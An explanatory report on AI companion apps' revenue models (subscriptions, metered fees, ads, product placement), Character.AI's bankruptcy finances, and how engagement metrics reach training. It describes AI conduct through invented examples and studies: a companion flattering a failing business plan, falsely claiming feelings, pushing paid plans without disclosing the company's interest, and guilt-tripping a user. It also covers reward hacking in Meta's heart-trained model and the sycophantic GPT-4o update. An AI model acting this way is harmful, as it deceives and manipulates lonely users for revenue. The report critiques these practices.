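# Revenue Models of AI Companions and Their Pressure on Honest Behavior

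## What is an AI companion, and what does honesty require of it?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for company, whether as a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor, or just someone to talk to. Ordinary chatbots answer a question or finish a task, while companions, according to *Me Myself and AI* (Autonomy Institute, 2025), build rapport over time, often with a human-like avatar, a personality that the user can adjust, and a long-term memory.

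Two kinds of product serve as AI companions. Companion apps, such as Replika, Nomi and Chai, mainly sell a simulated relationship with an AI character. Assistants, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose chatbots that some people also use for company. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied five widely used companion apps. Users of such apps can choose a character's looks, gender, age, background story and written "thoughts", and can talk to it by voice or video call. According to figures the paper cites, the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. The Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that Chai and Replika have millions of active users.

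### How many people use them

Estimates of how many Americans use AI companions depend heavily on how pollsters ask. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 4% use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Three months later, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

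Most of that gap seems to come from differing definitions. The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement or entertainment, which two thirds of the group had used it for. A fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. Nine percent of the group had used it for romantic chat, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users.

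The numbers are higher among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

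Assistants reach far more people than companion apps do. In *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on the Pew survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer use Character.AI, a service built around AI characters. In Elon's group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures count use for any purpose. Elon's pollsters also recruited people by asking about models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so they may have missed people who talk only to Replika. Even so, honesty toward lonely users is a concern for widely used assistants as well as for a few niche apps.

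Many of these users report benefits. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they feel worse. Still, 59% would rather talk with friends and family, while 11% prefer AI.

### How a company makes a chatbot

A chatbot's manner of speaking develops in several stages. In pretraining, engineers adjust a language model, a very large statistical program, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The model picks up grammar, facts and the ability to imitate almost any kind of speaker, including a devoted lover. In fine-tuning, the engineers train it further on a smaller set of chosen conversations so that it answers in the manner they want. Many developers add a reward model, a second model that scores replies, which they build from judgments such as which of two replies a human rater preferred. They use its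 scores either to train the chatbot toward higher-scoring replies or to pick the best of several drafts. Finally, the company places a system prompt, a block of written instructions, ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The prompt may set a character's name, temper and forbidden subjects. Some developers also publish the character they are aiming for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude, and the company uses the document in training.

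An AI companion's model runs only when something triggers it, usually a new message from the user. The app stores text that it presents as the character's memory, and the software adds this text to the model's input before the next reply.

### Four duties

Honesty in an AI companion requires more than not telling lies, because much of what can go wrong between a lonely person and a commercial chatbot involves no false statement. An honest companion has four duties: to say true things about the world, to say true things about itself, to disclose whose interests it serves, and to influence people only in ways that let them use their own judgment. In practice, these duties fall on the company, which trains or rents the model, writes its instructions and takes the money. Suppose Ana, who lives alone, talks most evenings to Leo, a character in an invented companion app.

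Ana pastes in her business plan for a café that, by her own figures, loses money on every cup. Leo replies, "I went through the numbers and they're solid. Any bank would say yes." This breaches the duty of truth about the world. It is also sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Leo could be sycophantic without saying anything false, for example by sincerely praising the café's name at length and leaving out the losses. OpenAI uses the word about its own models; according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, the company wanted them to act more like "a firm sounding board" and give out less praise. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Leo can still comfort Ana by telling her that her disappointment makes sense, without endorsing the plan.

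The next evening Leo writes, "I couldn't sleep last night. I kept thinking about what you told me." Leo does not sleep, and no model was running on Ana's conversation overnight, so the message breaches the duty of truth about itself, which covers a chatbot's nature, memory and feelings. Feelings are the difficult part because nobody has settled whether language models have any kind of experience. If Ana asks in earnest whether Leo loves her, a confident yes is dishonest, though a confident no may also claim more than anyone knows. An honest reply would explain that Leo is an AI character, that it produces affectionate text because a company designed it to, and that there is no good evidence that it loves her. This matters because 36% of Elon's companion users agreed that AI "cares about my well-being".

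Ana's free trial runs out, and she asks Leo, her AI companion, what to do. "If I were you I'd take the yearly plan," Leo says. "I think it'd be good for us." The yearly plan may be the better deal, but Leo breaches honesty by not mentioning that the company behind the character collects the fee. People expect a financial adviser on commission to mention the commission, and a character who poses as a friend has more reason to, because friends do not normally earn anything from their advice. A line in the terms of service Ana accepted months ago does little for her when she is weighing Leo's advice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an essay on its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI makes related promises to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. These promises describe how OpenAI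 intends to train and configure its models, and a user cannot check them by reading a chat.

Then Ana mentions a friend's birthday party. Leo writes, "Go, then. I'll just be here in the dark, hoping you remember me." This is emotional manipulation, which means using guilt, fear, neediness or similar pressure to steer a user in a way that bypasses their judgment. Research covered by the Harvard Gazette found that companion apps do send messages like this when users say goodbye. An appeal to feeling is not manipulative in itself. "Your friend would be hurt if you missed it" also works on Ana's emotions, but it gives her a true and relevant reason, which she can weigh and reject. A useful test is whether the message would still influence Ana if she knew exactly how and why it reached her. The reason about her friend would. Her guilt about leaving Leo should fade, since Leo is a program and isn't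 waiting for her, though some people would still feel guilty even with full knowledge.

An AI companion can meet one duty of honesty while breaching another, so it helps to keep the duties separate. Suppose a companion tells Ana: "Your discount ends in forty minutes, the company would love you to subscribe, and you did tell me nights are your worst time." Every clause could be true, and the message is open about the company's commercial interest, but it still pressures Ana by using a vulnerability she revealed in confidence. A company that checked only for false statements would allow this message.

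### When is "I missed you" a lie?

Ana comes back to the app after a week away, and her companion, Leo, greets her with "I missed you." Taken literally, this breaches the companion's duty to tell the truth about itself. But an actor who declares love on stage deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is a performance, and Ana may likewise know that Leo is an AI. She may even have chosen his name, job and temperament herself. Anthropic calls such lines "performative assertions". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi accepts them even under a strict personal code against lying, provided the speaker is explicitly playing devil's advocate or another character.

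Companion apps have difficulty meeting that condition because several of them blur the frame by design. Rauh and colleagues describe how Replika gives its character a room and a "diary", which strengthen the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed. In Linky, another of the five apps they examined, many apparent humans message the user, so the app resembles a human dating service. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. They list mechanisms that blur the boundary between real life and fantasy among the features that manufactured intimacy. The sample is small and came largely from online communities and public posts about such relationships, so it shows that the blurring occurs but gives little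 evidence of how often.

A serious counterargument is that adults cry over novels and fall half in love with film characters, and a companion that interrupted every tender line with a disclaimer would spoil something its users chose and enjoy. Many users remember that the relationship is fictional without being reminded. One respondent to the Elon survey wrote that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does." "I missed you" is probably harmless to that person, but the same message is a deception for someone who has come to believe that Leo waits by the door.

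Whether "I missed you" is a fiction or a lie therefore depends on the context. It is a fiction Ana chose if she entered the story knowing it was one and can step out whenever she likes. If she seriously asks whether Leo really missed her, she must get a straight answer. Answering in character ("Of course I did, how can you doubt me?") would turn the fiction into a lie. A company also cannot rely forever on the choice Ana made on the first day, because a user may drift from playing along to believing without ever deciding to. In the Elon survey, 15% said their chatbot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality.

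By knowingly agreeing to the story, Ana waived the literal truth of what Leo says about himself. She still has a claim to know whose interests the story serves, and she did not invite the company to use her affection to get more of her time or money. When Leo greets her with "I missed you," he puts no pressure on her. But when the company's software sends the same words as a phone notification because she has not opened the app since yesterday, they are meant to bring her back, and they affect her real evening. Some users do ask for a jealous or clinging partner, and within a plot that is their business. But the plot in a companion app is largely about whether the user stays, so the same message can be both a jealous scene and a real attempt to keep her online. There may be no clean rule for that case, but a reasonable default would be to drop the role whenever Ana's real plans, health or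 spending are at stake.

### When the design serves the company

Software researchers call features that work this way dark patterns. Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier work: a dark pattern is any interface that changes how choices or information reach users in a way that benefits the company and leaves users worse off, whether or not anyone intended that result. A classic example is a cancel button that takes six screens to find. Including unintended effects matters for chatbots because training can produce a clinging or flattering character that nobody at the company set out to write. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the five apps, and the team recorded a total of 87 dark patterns in the flow of information alone, including misleading claims. This is a count of design features by trained observers and does not measure harm to users. Chen and Hiniker extend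 the idea to the relationship itself with "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns," which exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, for instance when a chatbot claims to need the user's care.

Both definitions depend on who benefits, which in turn depends on how the company gets paid. Fixed monthly fees, charges per message or gift, ads beside the chat, and paid recommendations inside it each make different behavior profitable. The next question is which of the four duties each revenue model strains.

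## How do these apps make money, and how much do they make?

The company behind Leo, Ana's invented companion, can earn money from her in four ways. It can sell her a flat subscription, which costs the same each month or year however much she uses the app. Character.AI's subscription cost $9.99 a month in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company can also use metered pricing, charging her for each message, image, call or virtual gift, often in an in-app currency of coins or gems that she buys with real money. It can show her labelled advertisements beside or below Leo's replies and charge the advertiser. Or it can arrange product placement, in which Leo recommends something in his own words and the company earns a fee or commission.

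Many apps combine these revenue sources. Character.AI relied on subscriptions at first, then launched advertising in mid-2025 and introduced in-app purchases in early 2026. ChatGPT sells subscriptions and carries labelled advertisements. Product placement revenue is the hardest of the four to estimate, because neither the app-store estimates nor Character.AI's court filings list any.

### What the app-store estimates show

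Most published figures for this market come from firms that estimate spending through Apple's and Google's app stores. One of them, Appfigures, estimated that the 337 companion apps active in the first half of 2025 took in $82 million in those six months. That was 64% more than a year earlier, which implies about $50 million for the first half of 2024. Appfigures gave its analysis to TechCrunch, and BusinessGhana (2025) republished it.

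Very little of that money reaches the typical app. The top tenth of the apps generate 89% of the revenue. If that split held for the half-year, about 34 apps averaged $2.1 million each, and the other 300 or so averaged $30,000, or $5,000 a month. Appfigures left out apps that launched since 2022 but later disappeared from the stores for lack of users or revenue. The odds for a new companion app are therefore worse than these averages suggest, and a small developer has strong reasons to copy whatever the leading apps do to make people pay.

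Appfigures estimates that users spent $162.8 million on romantic companion apps and $164.8 million on general ones in the first half of 2026. The total, $327.6 million, is four times the figure for a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports $150 million of mobile revenue for the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the first quarter of 2023. The two estimates are consistent, but they may rest on the same store data, in which case they do little to confirm each other.

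The market has clearly grown, but "four times" is probably not a reliable measure of how much. The 2025 total covered a single category, which Appfigures defined as apps where the user talks with premade or user-made characters "meant to embody an actual personality". This excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 2026 figures cover two categories, which together may not include the same range of apps as the old one. Since a few apps earn nearly all the money, including or excluding a single large one can change the total substantially. Character.AI was earning about $30 million a year in mid-2025, so counting it or leaving it out could change a half-year total of $82 million by up to $15 million.

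Indicator's *ai companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* puts the number of companion apps in the stores at almost 500, which is further evidence that the category is loosely defined. The 2025 analysis also projected a little over $120 million for the whole of 2025, which is odd because it implies a second half far weaker than the first in a market that was growing by 64% a year. These estimates are good enough to show that companion apps earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, not billions, but they are a poor basis for precise growth rates.

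### What the store estimates leave out

Store estimates miss money that never passes through a store, such as website subscriptions and direct payments from advertisers. Character.AI had to tell a bankruptcy court where it receives its cash, and Rijo (2026) describes the arrangement in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. Subscriptions bought on the website go through Stripe, a payment processor, into one bank account. Apple and Google pay the proceeds from the mobile apps into a second account, and advertising partners wire their payments directly to that same account.

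App store estimates can miss a large share of a company's revenue. In August 2026, Character.AI earned about $2.5 million of its $5.3 million in revenue from advertising, so a store estimate would have missed nearly half of its income even before counting web subscriptions.

Estimates that cover only Apple's store and Google Play also miss Android revenue in mainland China, where Google Play does not operate and users get their apps from stores run by phone makers and internet companies. The Chinese company MiniMax offers its companion app Talkie abroad and a sister app, Xingye, at home, so these estimates leave out whatever Xingye earns on Android phones there.

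Apple and Google typically keep between 15% and 30% of what a user pays through their app stores. Some published revenue estimates include these fees and others exclude them, so two correct figures for the same app can differ by almost a third.

The totals rarely separate one revenue model from another, which is their most serious limit for the question of honesty. App stores use "in-app purchase" for both monthly subscriptions and bundles of virtual coins. Indicator cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a competitor of Appfigures, that the companion app Linky took in $700,000 through in-app purchases in one month. Readers cannot tell from that number alone whether Linky's users paid for another month of access or for each further moment of attention, and the two give a company quite different reasons to shape a character's behavior.

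### Character.AI's accounts

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company keep operating under a court's supervision, often so that it can sell itself. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration on how the business had made and lost money. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue figures from the declaration. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the spending figures from the news outlet 404 Media.

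| | Compute cost per month | Subscriptions per month | Advertising per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million (January) | none |
| 2025 | $10 million | – | $0.5 million (July) |
| 2026 | about $7 million (average, January to August) | $2.8 million (August) | $2.5 million (August) |

Compute cost is what the company pays to generate the model's replies, though the totals here may also include some training. The 2026 average is the reported $56.1 million divided by eight months.

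Adams's sworn figures are better evidence than an outsider's estimate. He presented them to support the company's request to sell itself, and he is a senior managing director at the firm the company proposed as its financial adviser. But it is hard to see what he would gain by exaggerating the losses to prospective buyers.

The company went bankrupt while its revenue was at its highest. Subscriptions had more than quadrupled since January 2024, which Adams attributes partly to more marketing, and advertising had grown fivefold in 13 months. In March 2026 the company renegotiated its deal with a large advertising provider, which sells the ad space automatically and shares the revenue. Advertising and subscriptions account for all of the $5.3 million in August, so the in-app purchases the company introduced early that year must have been small, unless it counted them under subscriptions.

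Costs also fell. According to Adams, the company moved its models to cheaper chips and stopped building large models from scratch, adapting freely available ones instead. Compute spending halved in two years, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

#### Revenue and cost per user

Character.AI had about 20 million users in February 2025. At that number, the company's best monthly revenue works out to $0.27 per user, against $0.50 for compute at the 2025 rate. This comparison makes the company's finances look better than they were, because the revenue is from 2026 while the costs and users are from 2025. In mid-2025, revenue was about $2.5 million a month, or roughly $0.13 per user. According to the declaration, the company had 12 million monthly users in 2026, which works out to about $0.44 in revenue and $0.58 in compute per user.

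All of these figures are rough. The company spent several months from October 2025 removing open-ended chat for users under 18, and Rijo notes that it is unclear from the filing whether the count of 12 million came before or after that change. August was also the best month for revenue, while the compute figure is an average over eight months. The ratio of revenue to compute costs is more reliable because it does not depend on the number of users. Revenue covered about a quarter of compute costs in mid-2025 and about three quarters in 2026.

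Those few cents pay for a lot of conversation. Adams puts the average at about 120 minutes a day per active user. If all 12 million monthly users chatted that much every day, each hour of chat would cost Character.AI about one cent in compute and bring in less than that. Many monthly users surely open the app only occasionally, so the true hourly figures are higher, but they would still be small. Rijo calls two hours a day unusually high for a consumer app and sees it as the reason the platform appealed to advertisers.

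Few of these users pay. At $9.99 each, $2.8 million a month corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or a little over 2% of monthly users, though discounts and store fees would change that number somewhat. Each subscriber's ten dollars had to support about 43 people, whose combined compute alone cost about $25 a month. A company in this position can charge more, persuade more people to pay, find someone else to pay for the free users, or make each reply cheaper. Character.AI tried at least three of these within about two years.

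#### Does the bankruptcy show that companionship cannot pay?

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, concludes from the filing that many AI companies face similar costs. He argues that the others survive because investors keep giving them money or because, like Google and Meta, they can cover the losses with advertising revenue. He also reports that, by Character.ai's own account, its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal troubles.

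Character.AI's finances support his view. Its monthly loss in August was larger than its average monthly spending on compute, so the company would probably have lost money even if its models had cost nothing to run. But the comparison also weakens the case that AI itself was the problem, because it means that other costs, including about $2.5 million a month in salaries and benefits, were enough to make the company fail at its level of revenue. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued the company over the suicides and self-harm of teenagers, and by Rijo's account the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. The company still had about $59 million in the bank when it filed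 for bankruptcy, enough for roughly seven months of losses.

Competitors also seem to have found cheaper ways to run a similar service. Sacra's investor research report *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts Chai's subscription and other recurring revenue at about $40 million a year, with over 10 million users. That is at most about $0.33 per user per month, less than Character.AI earned per user in August 2026. Chai keeps its costs down partly by using its own smaller models, which cost less per reply. Replika has far fewer users but earns more from each because it relies more on subscriptions. These comparisons don't prove that Chai or Replika makes a profit, because they don't include total costs. But they do suggest that Character.AI's losses came from its mix of heavy use, free access and expensive models rather than from offering companionship.

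The sale gives another indication of what such a business is worth. On December 2, 2026, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, The News International, 2026). Disney bid a further $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A judge must still approve both deals at a hearing set for December 7 and 8, and 42 state attorneys general have objected over the transfer of users' chats.

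Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for the app equals about six months of revenue at the August rate, or less than $3 per monthly user. The buyer says it will keep the platform running. It will face the same economics, but without the accounts of users under 18, which the company says it will not transfer.

### The margin on one user

A simple formula makes it easier to see which behavior each revenue model rewards. Let M be the company's margin on one user in one month:

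M = F + (r + p − c)n

Here F is the flat fee and n is the number of messages the user sends that month. Per message, r is what advertisers pay, p is what the user pays, and c is the compute cost. For a free user who sees no advertisements, F, r and p are zero, so M is −cn, a loss that grows with every message.

Lifetime value is the total margin a company expects from a user before that user leaves. It depends on churn, the share of users who leave each month. If churn is 10%, a user's chance of remaining shrinks by a tenth each month, and adding up those chances gives an average stay of 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 months. Lifetime value is the monthly margin per user, M, divided by monthly churn. This formula assumes constant churn, but in most apps many people leave early and the rest stay longer. It also treats a dollar next year as worth a dollar today.

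Suppose Ana pays $10 a month for Leo, an AI companion, and sends 1,000 messages a month. If each reply costs the company $0.002, her messages cost it $2, so its monthly margin, M, is $8. At 10% monthly churn, the company can expect a total margin of $80 from her subscription. At 8% churn, it can expect $100.

If the company could get Ana to chat half as much and she stayed just as long, M would rise to $9 and her lifetime value to $90. Cutting churn from 10% to 8% instead would raise her lifetime value by twice as much. Under a flat fee, the company therefore profits from keeping Ana subscribed but loses a little when she chats more.

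People who talk to a companion more may also stay longer, so usage and churn are hard to separate in practice. At 8% churn, Ana could send up to 1,800 messages a month before her lifetime value fell back to $80. If it took an 80% rise in chatting to cut churn by two points, the company would break even, and if it took a smaller rise, the company would come out ahead. The formula shows only how much chatting a company could afford to encourage, and it would take evidence to establish whether more chatting really lowers churn.

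With other revenue models, the number of messages matters much more. The following table keeps the compute cost at $0.002 and uses invented prices.

| Revenue model | Monthly margin at 1,000 messages | Monthly margin at 2,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $10 | $8 | $6 |
| Metered, $0.01 per message | $8 | $16 |
| Advertising, $0.003 per message | $1 | $2 |
| Advertising, $0.001 per message | −$1 | −$2 |

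At 1,000 messages, the flat fee and the metered price earn the same amount. If Leo then says something that keeps Ana up for another hour, the extra messages cost the company money under the flat fee but add to its profit under metering. Advertising rewards longer conversations only when advertisers pay more for a message (r) than the reply costs (c).

Character.AI had apparently not reached that point. Its advertising revenue in August 2026 was a little over a third of its average monthly compute bill. Even if free users sent only half of all messages and saw every advertisement, advertising would have covered about 70% of the cost of answering those messages. These are averages, and the cost of one additional reply may be lower. Still, the company seems to have lost money on a typical free user's extra messages, even with advertising.

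That may not have restrained Character.AI much. A company whose advertising revenue has grown fivefold in a year can expect r to exceed c soon, and it may want its users to be in the habit of long sessions by then. Long sessions also give free users more occasions to subscribe and look good to investors. These are predictions from incentives, and the bankruptcy figures don't show how the company's managers reasoned.

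The example's compute cost is probably too high for a large companion app today. Sacra reports that Character.AI handled over a billion queries a day. Spread over that many queries, $7 million a month comes to about $0.0002 each, a tenth of the figure in Ana's example. (A query may not correspond exactly to one message, so this too is rough.) At that price, another 1,000 messages from Ana would cost the company about 20 cents out of her $10. As replies get cheaper, long conversations take much less out of the flat fee, and profit depends almost entirely on keeping the subscriber. Cheaper replies also lower the advertising rate at which a free user's extra messages become profitable. Sacra describes an improvement in January 2026 that halved the cost of each token, a small piece of text. A cut of that size in c would halve that rate.

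Product placement fits the formula less neatly. A commission can count as part of r. If the company earns $5 on a sale and Leo generates one sale per 1,000 messages, that adds half a cent per message. But the company can also raise this income without more messages, by making Leo's recommendations more persuasive. The same is partly true of virtual gifts, where a sale may depend more on one well-timed request than on the length of the chat.

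The formula also omits some costs. If an app store keeps 30% of Ana's fee, F falls to $7 and her lifetime value at 10% churn falls from $80 to $50, which gives the company a reason to steer her toward paying on its website. The formula leaves out marketing too. If the company spends $60 on advertising to find one subscriber like Ana, it makes $20 on her without the store's cut but loses $10 with it. Lawsuits are also missing, and they tend to arrive years after the conversations that caused them, so a manager who judges a new version of Leo by next month's margin and churn will not see their cost.

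## How does a revenue target reach a model's training?

Suppose Ana subscribes to an AI companion called Leo, and the company behind it wants 20% more subscription revenue next year. Its engineers would struggle to train Leo on that goal directly, because Ana pays only once a month and nobody can tell which of Leo's thousand replies persuaded her to renew. The engineers need a signal that arrives sooner and more often, so the company uses a series of substitutes for revenue.

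Managers first turn the revenue goal into a product metric, a number the company's software can log every day. Under a flat subscription, the margin formula suggests reducing churn, so they might pick the share of new users still active after 30 days. Under metered pricing or advertising, they might pick messages per user. The product team then uses the metric to judge A/B tests, which compare a random group of users given a new version of Leo with another group kept on the old one.

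A test of 30-day retention takes at least 30 days and produces one result for a whole version of the model, but training requires a score for every reply. Engineers therefore look for a user behavior that occurs within seconds or minutes and tends to go along with staying, such as sending another message or tapping a heart. They can build a reward model that predicts this behavior and train Leo to score well on it. Each of these measures only loosely matches the one it replaces. Ana may stay because Leo gives her good advice or because she feels guilty about leaving, and the retention figure is the same in either case.

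The metric can affect what Leo says at four points:

- the training reward, when engineers adjust the model toward replies that score well
- the choice between candidates, when they train several versions and managers release the one that tests best
- the system prompt or persona, when staff rewrite Leo's instructions and keep the wording that tests best, leaving the model itself alone
- the interface, when designers change the buttons, notifications and pictures around the conversation.

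### Longer conversations as the goal

Developers were measuring AI companions by the length of their conversations years before ChatGPT. Microsoft released XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old woman, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) proposed measuring success by "conversation-turns per session", the average number of exchanges in one sitting. XiaoIce's developers averaged it over one to six months because they wanted long-term engagement. They noted that bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can sometimes raise the number, and that skills that help users complete a task often lower it in the short term because people finish sooner. A team that optimized only for the short-term number would have had a reason to make XiaoIce less useful.

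According to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), XiaoIce's average session reached 23 turns, and the longest one in China lasted 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. The paper presents such long sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value to users. They may be, but a conversation longer than a day could also be a sign that the user is unwell, and counting turns is not enough to tell which.

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, built a reward model from its users' behavior, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded what the user did next. They labelled a reply engaging if the user kept chatting, and not engaging if the conversation ended there or soon afterward. Other versions based the label on whether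 the user pressed the retry button to get a different reply. They then trained a small language model to predict these labels. From then on, the chatbot drafted four replies to each user message and the app sent the one with the highest score, which changed what users saw without changing the chatbot's own training.

Conversations grew by up to 70% compared with those with the same chatbot without the reward model. The team then followed groups of at least 10,000 new users each for 30 days.

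| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 newcomers were still around on day 30 without the reward model, about 13 would be with the best version. Parts of the paper read like a draft, with an "X" in place of some figures, but the retention effects are well outside their error margins of about 4.5 points.

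In the table, rewarding continued chat lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least, so long conversations and loyal users are separate goals. A company that charges a flat subscription would do better to avoid replies that users reject. That could be harmless, since people surely press retry when a reply makes no sense, but they may also press it when a reply is true and unwelcome. Irvine and colleagues did not measure honesty, so their results don't show how much the reward model learned to avoid each kind of reply.

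### Training on hearts

Two papers from Meta describe this process at a much larger company. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal from users of Meta AI, the company's assistant, that was frequent enough to train on and related to retention. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of replies a user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, so they chose hearts. This is a correlation, and people who already like the assistant probably both give more hearts and stay longer.

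The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness kept a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested all three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. Safety scores also fell. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise was only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies, but the change in the model's manner was easy to see. Its tone became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The hearts reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the other rewards and checks had to protect factual accuracy.

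The team chose hearts as a training signal because they were linked to retention, but people also tend to give a heart when a conversation ends warmly. The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing what the designers wanted.

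In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) write that the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Between January 2024 and April 2025 they built 15 versions and released the last eight to the public, testing each on live users for seven days. They tracked breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them once they had started). Seven of the eight public versions raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

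In this project, the team used the metric both in the training reward and to choose between candidates. Human annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main score. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used these predictions only to help select training examples. It decided against using them directly as rewards, partly because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and the resulting model favored it.

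This restraint followed partly from a commercial failure. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated any figure above 65% as a warning. This limit protects engagement from errors in the reward model, and any benefit to honesty is a side effect. Nie and colleagues did run safety classifiers, adversarial tests and standard benchmarks of factual knowledge. But the eleven main characteristics they list as monitored in replies, such as emoji, lists and preachy tone, do not include flattery or deception. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. They count this as an improvement, but a reader cannot tell how much of it came at the expense of honest disagreement.

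### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in an assistant, ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the assistant's default model at the time. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

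OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

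An invented example shows how changing a weight can do this. Suppose engineers score Leo's replies to Ana's café plan by adding a helpfulness score to *w* times the chance that she taps thumbs-up. An honest reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and has a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 70% chance. The totals are 0.8 + 0.2*w* and 0.6 + 0.7*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.4. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.5, hoping to make better use of feedback, makes the training favor the flattering reply without writing any instruction to flatter.

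OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test, a decision it now calls wrong.

For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers built many candidate updates and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that one, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come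 back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH kept conversations going and validated users too readily, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the A/B test results it looks at, but does not say that return visits favored this model.

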